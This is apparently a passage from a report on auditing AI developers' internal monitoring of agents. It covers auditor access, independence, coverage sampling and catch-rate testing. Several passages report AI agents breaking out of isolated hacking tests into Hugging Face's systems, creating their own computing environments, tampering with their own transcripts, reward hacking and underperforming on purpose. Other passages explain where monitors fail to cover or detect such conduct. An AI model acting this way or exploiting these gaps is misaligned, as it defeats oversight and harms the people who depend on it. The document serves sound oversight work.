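The terms in the first row were the worst for readers. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a summary and could not learn whether anything was missing from it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The later OpenAI agreements are better in this respect, and Anthropic's agreement with METR is better still. These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

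Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would seriously weaken an audit of internal monitoring. It does limited harm to a review of alignment tests, because Transluce can report on the same kind of test for released models. But agents running on unreleased models are a large part of what internal monitoring is for, and an auditor under the same restriction could find that nobody monitored them and be unable to publish that. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on them, but the public will have to trust that it does.

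Even METR's generous access terms at Anthropic exclude customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged information (confidential communications with lawyers). Excluding privileged information is normal, but a company that had its lawyers run incident investigations could withhold many of the records from an auditor. The auditor should ask for a list of the incidents that lawyers handled, with dates and outcomes, even if she can't read the files.

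METR has good habits for reporting redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, it read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions, including their general scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons (METR, 2026). In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on five passages that the public can't see and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed the types of material left out of the published report, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. This information at least lets readers judge how far they are relying on METR's word.

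The more heavily a report is redacted, the more readers have to rely on the auditor. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The redactions are unsurprising, because Anthropic regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and research speed is closely tied to both. The findings still alarmed people who worry that companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. A redacted report can therefore have influence, even though outsiders can't redo its calculations or look for errors they suspect.

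Findings about monitoring should be relatively easy to publish, because an auditor can report that staff handled 188 of 200 sampled flags on time without revealing how any monitor works. The auditor and the developer should agree in advance that the developer may not redact the claims tested, the verdict on each one, the sample sizes or the reasons the auditor could not reach a conclusion. They should also agree on a date after which the auditor can publish, since an open-ended delay works much like a veto. A delay of a few weeks gives the developer time to fix a weakness.

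### When auditors compete to be lenient

The strongest reason to doubt auditors whom developers choose and pay comes from finance. Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, used to charge investors for their ratings but began charging borrowers in the 1970s. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then pay only those whose ratings they used. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

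Letting developers choose their auditors can favor lenient ones even when no one is corrupt. If a monitoring system is so borderline that any honest auditor would have a 50% chance of passing it, a developer that sounds out four auditors has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of finding at least one who would pass it, assuming they judge independently. The auditors who win business this way will tend to be the lenient ones, and the others will notice that being stricter lost them the work.

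The comparison fits Accenture fairly well, since its client chose it, pays it and can hire someone else. It also fits METR to some extent, because upsetting Anthropic would lose METR no fee but would lose it the access it needs to evaluate the models. Only a few developers matter, and each can replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one. I don't expect this to make METR suppress a serious finding, because its reputation for candour also attracts its donors. The pressure is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to call a weakness "serious" or how hard to press for a log that the developer doesn't want to share.

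### Testing the remedies

Pooled funding would end direct payments from developers to their auditors. All developers would contribute, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a separate body would pay the auditors. The United States already funds the board that oversees its financial auditors largely through fees on listed companies. Cost is not a serious obstacle. If Anthropic spread its planned $1 billion evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues put a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more. The pool has to be compulsory, though, because a developer could leave a voluntary one after a bad report. And if developers still decide which auditors to let in, auditors will compete for access instead of fees.

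**Assignment by a third party** addresses the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own auditors, and it has some experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

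The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are harder to arrange for monitoring. A second inspector can test the same chimney, but a developer may have rebuilt its monitor by the time anyone returns. Far fewer organisations can test a monitor than can measure smoke, and some of them have ties to the developer, so an official might have only two or three to choose from.

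Political resistance is another obstacle. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the regulator did not adopt the idea. The proposal in California to let officials assign auditors could meet the same resistance.

Licensing auditors does less to secure their independence than its supporters hope. The big rating agencies had official recognition from the US government when they misjudged mortgage securities, and Andersen's accountants had licences when they approved Enron's accounts. A regulator can use licences to enforce minimum conditions, such as a ban on selling other services to the same client, and can threaten to withdraw them. But licensing doesn't change who picks the auditor. Demanding requirements may also leave the work to a few large firms, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft has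 warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

**Liability** would let people who relied on a careless report sue the auditor. Andersen faced that threat throughout its work for Enron and approved the accounts anyway. Damages from an AI catastrophe could also be far more than an auditor could pay. Illinois defines a catastrophe partly as damage above $1 billion, and METR's $71 million in commitments would cover about 7% of that. An auditor who could lose everything over one missed incident would either stop auditing or make her conclusions so narrow that nobody could rely on them. It would be more reasonable to make her liable only for false statements about her own work, such as reporting that she sampled 200 flags when she looked at only 20.

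Assigning auditors and paying them from pooled funds is therefore the most promising combination, provided that the assigned auditor has a legal right of access. Until the law grants that right, developers can voluntarily adopt parts of this arrangement. A board committee, rather than the managers whose work the auditor will examine, could choose her and appoint her for several years, so that she doesn't lose the job over one harsh report. The developer could also preserve the flags she sampled and the monitor's settings on each date. A second auditor could then repeat part of her work, and the first auditor would know from the start that this might happen.

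## Testing whether monitoring covers all the activity it should

An auditor with good access and the right to publish can start with coverage, because a monitor can't flag a run it never reads. She might test the claim drafted earlier, that between July and September monitors read the complete log of at least 99.9% of agent runs on the company's systems, apart from listed exceptions. The monitoring team can easily count the runs its monitors read, but it may not know the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate the percentage.

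### Finding every place where agents run

The auditor first lists every place where agents run. These include coding tools and less obvious places such as training, tests of new models, data processing and rented machines. Some agents also start other agents to do part of their task. If she asks the monitoring team for the list, she will mostly get the places it already monitors. She should also ask the people who supply the computing power, model access and permission to use other systems that every agent needs. She can ask a few engineers how they start agents when they are in a hurry, since they may not use the official tool.

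Even a developer that is searching hard can overlook a model that is still running. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, staff had reported by 23 July 2026 that everything running on the family of models involved was off. On 29 July they found and shut down another version with little traffic. They had also removed six computing environments that the agents had created for themselves. The company's plans would not have included those six, so an auditor needs records of what actually ran.

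### Counting the runs

Next she needs a count of runs from a source that the monitoring team doesn't control. Three kinds of record are useful, and each misses different runs.

| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bills | Machine hours, or the amount of text a model processed, for each project | The number of runs, and agents whose costs fall under another project |
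| Access credentials | Each use of a key that lets an agent call a model or enter a system | The difference between several agents that share one key |
| Job schedulers (software that assigns work to machines) | Each job, with its owner and starting time | Agents that somebody starts directly on a laptop or server |

The auditor can compare two of these lists to estimate how many runs are on neither. Suppose the scheduler of a research cluster lists 900,000 runs, the credential records list 800,000, and 750,000 runs are on both lists. The scheduler therefore recorded 750,000 of the 800,000 runs in the credential records, or 93.75%. If it recorded the same share of all runs, there were 960,000 in total. The two lists together contain only 950,000, so about 10,000 runs are probably on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For agents, the estimate is likely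 to be too low, because the two systems often miss the same runs, such as those on an engineer's own machine.

The lists also have to be independent of the monitoring system. If the scheduler and the monitors both take their list of agents from the same internal register, an agent missing from the register will be missing from both. The auditor should run the query herself or watch someone run it, so that nobody can alter the result before she sees it. If the developer rents its computers, the provider's invoices are better, because they come from outside the company. She also has to check that agents cannot edit the records. According to METR's *Updates*, METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

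Some developers may not have good enough records for any of this. Charnock and colleagues note that METR compared several developers and found that they varied in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing. An auditor who can't establish a reliable total should report that and decline to confirm any coverage percentage, however carefully the monitoring team calculated it.

### Reconciling the two counts

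To reconcile the counts, the auditor explains every difference between her list and the monitoring records. In the earlier example, the developer put 2 million runs on its list of exceptions and said that monitors had read 47.96 million of the other 48 million. Suppose that her own list, without the exceptions, has 48.31 million entries. She has to account for 350,000 entries with no monitoring record:

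- 290,000 are restarts, where the scheduler gave the same run a second number after a machine failed;
- 20,000 are runs that started in September but ended in October, so they belong to the next quarter;
- 40,000 are runs that no monitor read.

She removes the first two groups, which leaves 48 million runs, of which monitors missed 0.08%. The claim holds only if the explanations are right. Someone could easily label a run "restart" because nobody can find it, so she should open perhaps a hundred of the 290,000 and check that each continues an earlier run. Any entry that nobody can explain should count as unmonitored.

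The auditor also has to match individual runs, because totals can agree by accident. For example, 40,000 duplicate monitoring records would hide 40,000 missing runs from the total. When both systems give a run the same identifying number, a computer can match all 48 million. The matching should go in both directions. If a monitoring record has no counterpart on the auditor's list, either the record is false or her list is incomplete, and in the second case she has to look for the place she missed.

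Even a perfect match shows only that monitoring received something from each run, and the log may still have gaps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a METR and Redwood Research team's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers (the sealed environments in which agents work) had reset or runs had ended early. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing each log with billing records. If the company's systems charged a project for 200,000 words of an agent's output and the log contains 180,000, a tenth of the output is missing.

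### Drawing the sample from the right list

Checking whether logs are complete requires opening them individually, and nobody can do that for 48 million runs. The auditor therefore takes a random sample, which she must draw from her own list of runs, never from the monitoring log.

Suppose two companies each complete a million runs. Monitors at the first company read all of them, while monitors at the second receive and read only half. A run enters the monitoring log only when a monitor reads it, so if the auditor draws 3,000 runs from each company's log, she will find that monitors read all of them at both companies. A bigger sample would give the same result. If she instead draws 3,000 runs per company from her own list of all runs, about 1,500 of the second company's will have no monitoring record.

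Financial auditors face the same problem when they look for debts that a company left out of its accounts. They can't find the missing debts in the list of recorded ones, so they check which of the company's payments after the end of the year were for earlier bills.

The calculation used earlier for late flags also shows how large the sample has to be. If a share *p* of runs is unmonitored, the chance that *n* random runs were all monitored is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a share of 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 4.9%, so an auditor who finds that all 300 were monitored can say with 95% confidence that the unmonitored share is under about 1%. She can't claim 99.9% coverage, because if 0.1% of runs were unmonitored, a sample of 300 would still have a 74% chance of including none of them. For that claim she needs about 3,000 runs, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Roughly, if all *n* sampled runs were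 monitored, the auditor can rule out an unmonitored share above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The total number of runs hardly matters, so 3,000 is enough for a company with 48 million runs or with 480 million.

If she finds an unmonitored run, she needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Claim about the unmonitored share (95% confidence) | Runs needed if all were monitored | If one was not | If two were not |
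|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The auditor should choose a row and column before she starts sampling. If she lets herself extend a sample of 3,000 runs to 4,750 after finding one unmonitored run, a developer that fails to monitor 0.1% of its runs has a nearly 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

Good developers can also fail a test that allows no unmonitored runs. A developer that fails to monitor 0.05% of its runs easily meets a claim of 99.9% coverage, yet a random sample of 3,000 runs will include at least one unmonitored run 78% of the time. If the auditor instead sampled 30,000 runs and allowed up to 20 unmonitored ones, the same developer would pass about 92% of the time, while a developer that misses 0.1% would pass less than 4% of the time. A computer can look up 30,000 monitoring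 records in minutes, so the auditor can limit slower work, such as checking whether logs are complete, to a few hundred of those runs.

### How a small percentage can hide a whole category

OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic could be accurate even though its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. The company may have counted only certain kinds of traffic, excluding the tests. Charnock and colleagues read the figure this way, as high coverage within one category of activity. That reading fits OpenAI's incident report, which says the company had focused this monitoring more on internal coding than on research. Alternatively, the total may have included the tests, but they were too few to raise the unmonitored share to 0.1%.

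A precise definition of the population solves the first problem but not the second. The test in question, ExploitGym, asks models to exploit 898 software vulnerabilities, so one model can complete it in 898 runs. A developer with 48 million runs in a quarter could put forty models through the whole test without monitoring any of them, and the unmonitored runs would still be less than 0.1% of the total. The quarter's figures might look like this:

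| Category | Runs | Runs that no monitor read | Share unread | Expected number in a random sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 41,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.005% | 2,563 |
| Data work and operations | 6,500,000 | 1,500 | 0.02% | 406 |
| Research and training | 464,000 | 500 | 0.11% | 29 |
| Hacking tests of new models | 36,000 | 36,000 | 100% | 2 |
| Total | 48,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.08% | 3,000 |

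An auditor who draws one random sample of 3,000 runs will probably see only two or three hacking tests, and has a 10% chance of seeing none. She may note that two runs in 3,000 were unmonitored and not investigate further. If she samples each category separately, the first hacking test she opens will reveal the gap. Even if half of these tests had been monitored, there would be only a one in a thousand chance that ten random ones had all been monitored. Four separate samples of 300 total 1,200 runs, less than half the size of the single sample.

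Separate samples have two statistical drawbacks. First, a clean sample of 300 runs supports only "under about 1%" for its own category, so the auditor still needs about 3,000 runs from any category where the developer claims 99.9%. Second, the more categories she tests, the more likely it is that one of her conclusions is wrong. To be 95% confident in four "under 1%" conclusions at once, she needs about 440 runs from each category instead of 300. If she also wants one figure for the whole company, she has to weight each category by its number of runs. A simple average of the four shares above would be 25%, about 300 times the true figure.

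The categories should reflect how much damage an agent could do. Agents that can reach model weights, change production systems or start training runs belong in separate categories from those that tidy up documents, and so do agents built on the company's strongest unreleased models. Access records are a good basis for sorting because they list what each agent could reach, regardless of what its owner said it was for. The auditor should fix the categories before she sees any results, so that the developer can't merge a badly monitored category into a larger, well-monitored one. If a category is very small, such as the 898 runs of a single hacking test, she can look up every run instead of sampling.

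She should calculate coverage by hours as well as by runs. If each hacking test in the table takes 20 hours and other runs average ten minutes, the tests are less than 0.1% of runs but about 8% of the hours agents worked. Long tests like these are realistic. In its own hacking tests, OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than its public products allow, and found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment.

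OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight and after it had improved its monitors. If the estimate is even roughly right, the incident got as far as it did largely because nobody had connected the monitors to the tests.

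### Checking the exemptions

Each exemption removes runs from the total without anyone having read them, so the auditor has to test the list of exemptions separately. Each entry should also have a review date, because an entry without one is likely to stay on the list after the reason for it no longer applies.

The auditor then checks whether the developer's reasons for exempting runs from monitoring are true. Suppose the developer exempts 200,000 runs because they took place on machines with no network connection. The auditor draws 100 of them at random and finds that in 12, the agent exchanged data with other systems. The developer's reason is false for those 12 runs, and probably for many thousands more. She should count all such runs as unmonitored.

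A reason for an exemption can also be true without justifying it. OpenAI tests its models' cybersecurity capabilities without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because blocking would hide what the models can do. That is a good reason to switch off blocking, but not to stop monitoring the logs, because a monitor that only reads logs doesn't affect a model's score. OpenAI has not said that it left out the monitors for this reason, but an auditor should expect to hear the argument and ask exactly which safeguard the test requires the company to switch off.

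Some runs are only partly exempt from monitoring, in that a cheaper, weaker monitor reads them instead of a strong one. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rules for sorting activity may accidentally send high-risk runs to the weaker monitors. A developer could then report 99.9% coverage even if its strongest monitor never read any run by an agent with access to model weights. The auditor should therefore record which monitor read each sampled run, and report how much of each category the strongest monitor covered.

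### Repeating the count after changes

A new coding tool, cluster of machines or kind of agent can create a gap in monitoring within days of an audit, and so can an update to the monitor. OpenAI warns in its incident report that security gaps can come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes". In that case, no single change would look important enough to prompt a review.

A claim of 99.9% coverage leaves little time to notice a gap. The quarter from July to September has 2,208 hours, so if agents work at a steady rate, stopping all monitoring for just over two hours uses up the developer's whole allowance unless someone reads the missed logs later. An auditor who visits once a year can't protect against this. The developer should compare the two counts automatically every day, separately for each category, and alert someone when they diverge. The auditor should then check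 that the comparison ran, that its lists were complete and that somebody responded to the alerts.

After every major change, the developer can also start a test run in each place on the list and check that it appears in the monitoring records within the promised hour. The run can be harmless, since it only tests whether the log arrives. The auditor should start some of these runs without telling the monitoring team when.

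Changes made in response to an audit or an incident need the same tests. Since the break-in, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests of its most capable models, and says its goal is to cover every workload that connects a model to tools. An auditor can make this goal testable by adding a date and a percentage of workloads to be covered. Until OpenAI reaches it, she should ask for a list of the workloads it hasn't covered, with the riskiest first.

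### The two reviews so far

Outsiders tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 (METR, 2026) and OpenAI's in July and August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the OpenAI review, which was separate from the six-day investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
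| Reviewers | One METR employee | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August |
| Subject | Part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems | Monitoring for misaligned agents, as it existed on and before 21 July |
| Access | Substantial access to relevant systems and information, with staff available for questions | Internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, documents, and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers |
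| Full report | 26 pages, for Anthropic; some METR staff received a redacted version | 61 pages, for OpenAI's researchers and security staff |
| Fixes | Anthropic had patched some of the faults when METR published its account | OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards; the reviewers have not verified this |

At Anthropic, the reviewer found several new vulnerabilities, though METR said none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. At OpenAI, the reviewers also found several new vulnerabilities, including ways agents could in principle have avoided monitoring.

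Both reviews were red-teaming exercises, which are good for finding gaps but don't measure how much activity the monitors read across a whole quarter. The OpenAI review came closer to a coverage audit, because one of its two main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored.

The reviewers estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, much less than the company's own figure might have led readers to expect. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* presents this as a share of all internal agent traffic from those models. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, describes it more narrowly as a share of traffic through one of the company's interfaces, the Responses API, and gives a separate figure of 99.2% for Codex, the company's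 coding agent. If Cross is right, coverage was very good for coding and much worse elsewhere, as in the invented table above.

These estimates are hard to compare with OpenAI's figure of "less than 0.1%" unmonitored, because the company and the reviewers may have measured different periods or meant different things by "traffic". According to Cross, 0.8% of Codex traffic was ineligible for monitoring, at least eight times the share OpenAI reported as unmonitored. For other traffic, the ineligible share was 6% to 25%, at least 60 times OpenAI's figure. "Eligible" traffic is traffic that a monitor could have read, whether or not one did, so actual coverage may have been lower than the reviewers' estimate.

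Two people with three weeks, the company's code and a dozen interviews could only narrow the unmonitored share to between one run in seventeen and one in four, most likely because they had no reliable count of all the activity. If so, they would have needed a better list of what ran to narrow the range further, and a larger sample of monitored runs would not have helped.

OpenAI's fixes to coverage should be among the easiest to verify. Someone from METR or Redwood Research could go back for a day, start a harmless run in each place the monitors had missed, and check whether each one appears in the monitoring records.

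## Testing whether monitors detect misconduct

Once the auditor knows which runs the monitors read, she can test how much of the misconduct in those runs they flag. A developer that claims a catch rate of, say, 80% also has to report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent runs that the monitor flags, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch 100% of the misconduct. Monitors often give each run a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the auditor should first record which threshold, instructions and version of the monitor the developer used during the period. Otherwise she may test a stricter monitor than the one that was running.

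### Re-scoring past incidents

In the easiest check, the auditor puts old runs that people have labelled as misconduct or innocent through the monitor again and recalculates the developer's score. This catches simple mistakes, which even careful evaluators make. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compared monitors that could read an agent's reasoning with monitors that could not, and for months gave their catch rates for one agent as 88% and 30% respectively. In July METR corrected these to 80% and 52%, which cut the difference from 58 percentage points to 28.

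The labels can also be wrong. METR's *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 agent transcripts, has an expected label error of 6% in one part. If 6% of the runs labelled "misconduct" are innocent, a perfect monitor will flag only 94% of them. The effect on false alarms is worse. If 6% of the runs labelled "innocent" contain misconduct, a perfect monitor will seem to have a false-alarm rate of 6%, so the set could not be used to confirm a rate of 0.1%. The auditor should have two people relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the monitor's results. An AI model could do some of the relabelling, preferably one from another company, because Anthropic has warned, according to Business Standard, that AI judges may favour models from their own developer.

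The auditor also needs to know how each incident got into the set. If the monitor itself found most of them, it will do well when tested on them. OpenAI has used an independent source, its own employees. According to GovAI, the company reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. Outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misconduct. If there were 20 such transcripts, the auditor could be 95% confident that the monitor flags more than 86% of the misconduct that employees notice, but she still wouldn't know how often it flags misconduct they miss.

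A large search at Anthropic had a similar limit. The company had found incidents in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. Its first search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This process found all four known incidents. But a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

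### Planting test cases

The auditor can plant harmless test cases among ordinary runs, so that she doesn't have to rely on misconduct somebody has already found. For the stolen password in the earlier example, she could leave a worthless password in an old file and have an agent use it to open an empty storage area. The monitor must not see her instruction to the agent, or it would rightly classify the act as authorised. Inserting an edited transcript into the stream of logs would be easier, but it wouldn't test whether the logging works.

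American regulators already require such tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues cite airport security, where the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories have to process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the results the testers already know. In AI, Apollo Research has tested two automated monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by inserting failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts and checking which ones the monitors missed.

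Suppose the monitors flag 40 of 50 planted cases. That is a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the monitors might miss anywhere from a ninth to a third of such misconduct. If the developer claims to catch more than 80%, the auditor would need to see at least 45 of the 50 cases flagged to confirm the claim with 95% confidence. Even a monitor that truly catches 90% would pass this test only 62% of the time. If the monitors instead flagged 400 of 500 cases, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 83%.

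The average also depends on which cases she chose. Perhaps the monitors flagged all 30 cases of stolen passwords but only 10 of 20 in which an agent quietly weakened a safety test. If she had planted 10 password cases and 40 safety-test cases, the same monitors would have scored about 60%. She should therefore report each kind separately, though 10 out of 20 gives an interval of 30% to 70%, which is too wide to be much use. She can't enlarge the sample by rewording a few ideas. If she wrote fifty versions of five stories, she would have closer to five tests than fifty, because a monitor that misses one version of a story will probably miss the others.

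### Writing, holding and retiring the cases

The auditor should write the test cases or commission them from someone who doesn't report to the monitoring team. She will need help from employees who know what an ordinary run looks like, such as security engineers. Otherwise, a case might mention a tool the company no longer uses, and it would look strange because of the tool rather than the misconduct.

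Before using a test case, an auditor has to make sure that it really contains misconduct. *Tampered ML* (2026), a study of whether AI models can find flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments, used a procedure that would work well here. Human reviewers saw an original design and an altered one side by side and chose the sounder. They were then told what the flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. An auditor could ask experienced engineers to do the same with pairs of transcripts. She should drop a case if the engineers don't think the misconduct is serious even after she explains it. If they missed it at first but agree once it is explained, she should keep the case, since these may be the most useful ones she has. She should also ask someone to pick out the staged runs from a mix of staged and real ones. If they can do it easily, the monitor may be reacting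 to the staging rather than the misconduct.

The auditor should store the test cases outside the developer's systems, because agents could read them there or later models could train on them. One senior person at the developer has to know about the test, so that nobody shuts down a cluster in response to a fake password, but this shouldn't be anyone who runs the monitoring. Giving a board committee a sealed list of the cases beforehand would settle any dispute about which flags came from the test.

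A good score on a set of test cases shows little once the monitoring team knows the cases. The team can adjust the monitor's instructions until it flags 49 of 50 known cases, without improving it much on anything else. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* gives some idea of how large the difference can be. The project tried many combinations of instructions and models and kept the best. It measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random bad run a higher score than a random innocent one. The best monitor scored 99.3% on the data used to tune it and 93.9% on separate test data, so it ranked pairs wrongly nearly nine times as often on the test data. Some of this difference may have arisen because the test data contained different kinds of misconduct.

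The auditor therefore has to stop using a test case to measure detection once she has explained it to the developer, though she can still use it to check that an old fault hasn't come back. She should have a second batch of cases ready to test the fix and a third for the following year.

The team can also learn about planted cases even if nobody discloses them, because reviewers open cases that the monitor flags. The cases that remain secret are mostly the ones the monitor missed, so an unchanged monitor would score close to zero if the auditor reused only those. The auditor therefore needs fresh cases of every kind, including easy ones.

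### Ten bad runs in a million

A monitor with a good catch rate can still give staff flags that are nearly all false alarms, because real misconduct is probably rare. Suppose that agents complete a million runs, ten of which contain serious misconduct. A monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag eight of those ten runs and about 1,000 of the others, so only about one flag in 126 would be correct.

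At a false-alarm rate of 5%, which researchers often use, the monitor would raise about 50,000 false flags while catching the same eight real cases. A score that combines the two rates can hide this difference. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the catch rate by the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. This score is reasonable for comparing models in a laboratory, but it rates a monitor with an 80% catch rate and 0.1% false alarms (0.799) almost the same as one with 84% and 5% (0.798). In live use, the second monitor would raise fifty times as many false flags and catch, on average, less than one more real case per two million runs.

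A higher catch rate can lead reviewers to find fewer bad runs if they have time to read only a few flags. If the developer raises the threshold so that the catch rate falls to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.01%, the monitor now flags six bad runs and about 100 innocent ones. Reviewers who open 50 of these flags at random will find nearly three of the six bad runs on average, whereas at the old setting they would usually have found none. The auditor should therefore ask for both rates at several thresholds before she criticises a developer for choosing a threshold with a lower catch rate.

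The false-alarm rate is easy to check. When misconduct is very rare, nearly every flag is false, so the number of flags divided by the number of runs is a close estimate. The auditor can read a few hundred flags to confirm that most of them are false.

### Reading runs that nobody flagged

Planted cases test only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought of. To look for other kinds, the auditor can have people read a random sample of unflagged runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this as a way to estimate what monitors miss without having people review every action.

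Reading a random sample of unflagged runs works for measuring how often a monitor misses common faults. Suppose that in one run out of 100 an agent claims to have completed a check that it skipped, and that the monitor catches 8,000 of the 10,000 cases in a million runs. The other 2,000 are among about 991,000 unflagged runs. If the auditor's team reads 3,000 of these, it should find around six missed cases. If the auditor also knows how many of the flags were correct, she could estimate that the catch rate is between 65% and 92%. At five minutes a run, the reading would take one person about six weeks.

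The method does not work well for rare misconduct. In the earlier example, the monitor missed two bad runs in a million. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged runs has a one in 500 chance of seeing either of them. If she finds nothing, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of unflagged runs contain misconduct, but that could still mean nearly 3,000 missed cases. If there were that many, the eight cases the monitor caught would give it a catch rate of only 0.3%.

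The auditor can improve her chances by reading more of the runs that are likelier to contain misconduct, such as those that scored just below the monitor's threshold and those by agents with access to model weights. But near misses only reveal misconduct that the monitor scored as fairly suspicious. To find misconduct that it gave a low score, she needs a signal that doesn't come from the monitor. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT by looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and having AI models examine whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused it. For internal agents, the signal could be an engineer undoing an agent's work or a complaint from another company.

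A false log can also mislead human readers. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tampered with what was recorded in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, according to Charnock and colleagues. A careful reader could have found nothing wrong with one of those transcripts. The auditor should compare at least some of the sampled transcripts with records that the agent couldn't alter.

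### Published catch rates

The published figures come from very different tests, so it would be a mistake to rank developers by them.

| What the monitors watched | Share caught | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal agents | Above 80% | The company's own figure; it tests this monitoring with staged transcripts |
| Anthropic's models during training | About 90% | Known cases of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored |
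| OpenAI's internal agents | Every case that employees had flagged | Only misconduct that employees noticed |
| GPT-5 doing a secret extra task | 52% without its reasoning, 80% with it | Average over several monitors; 5% false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing a secret extra task | 72% without its reasoning, 78% with a summary of it | Average over several monitors; 5% false alarms |
| Agents that cheated or deliberately underperformed | 80% to 90% | Best simple monitors on METR's labelled transcripts, with reasoning where available; 5% false alarms |

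GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. An auditor who plants cases in the live system can measure both.

In its experiment with GPT-5 and Claude, METR gave agents an ordinary software or research task and a secret second one, such as installing a program or copying a line of text into a file. There were six main tasks and nine secret ones. The monitor received the main task and the transcript, then estimated the probability that the agent was also doing something else. METR counted a run as caught if the estimate was above a threshold exceeded in only 5% of innocent runs. The 52% and 80% are averages over runs in which the agent completed the secret task. The monitors differed greatly in strength.

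METR rightly calls this early work. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the threshold falls, and for some pairs of agent and monitor the confidence interval was about 50 percentage points wide. The agents had no special training in concealment and often behaved conspicuously, so better-prepared agents might have evaded detection considerably more often. The monitors could also have had better instructions.

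The results at a 5% false alarm rate don't show how well a monitor would do at 0.1%, where the threshold for flagging a run would be much higher. The catch rate would almost certainly be lower, but 120 innocent runs are too few to measure how much lower, since a single false alarm among them is already a rate of 0.8%. An auditor who wants to know the catch rate in live conditions has to measure it at the threshold the developer uses.

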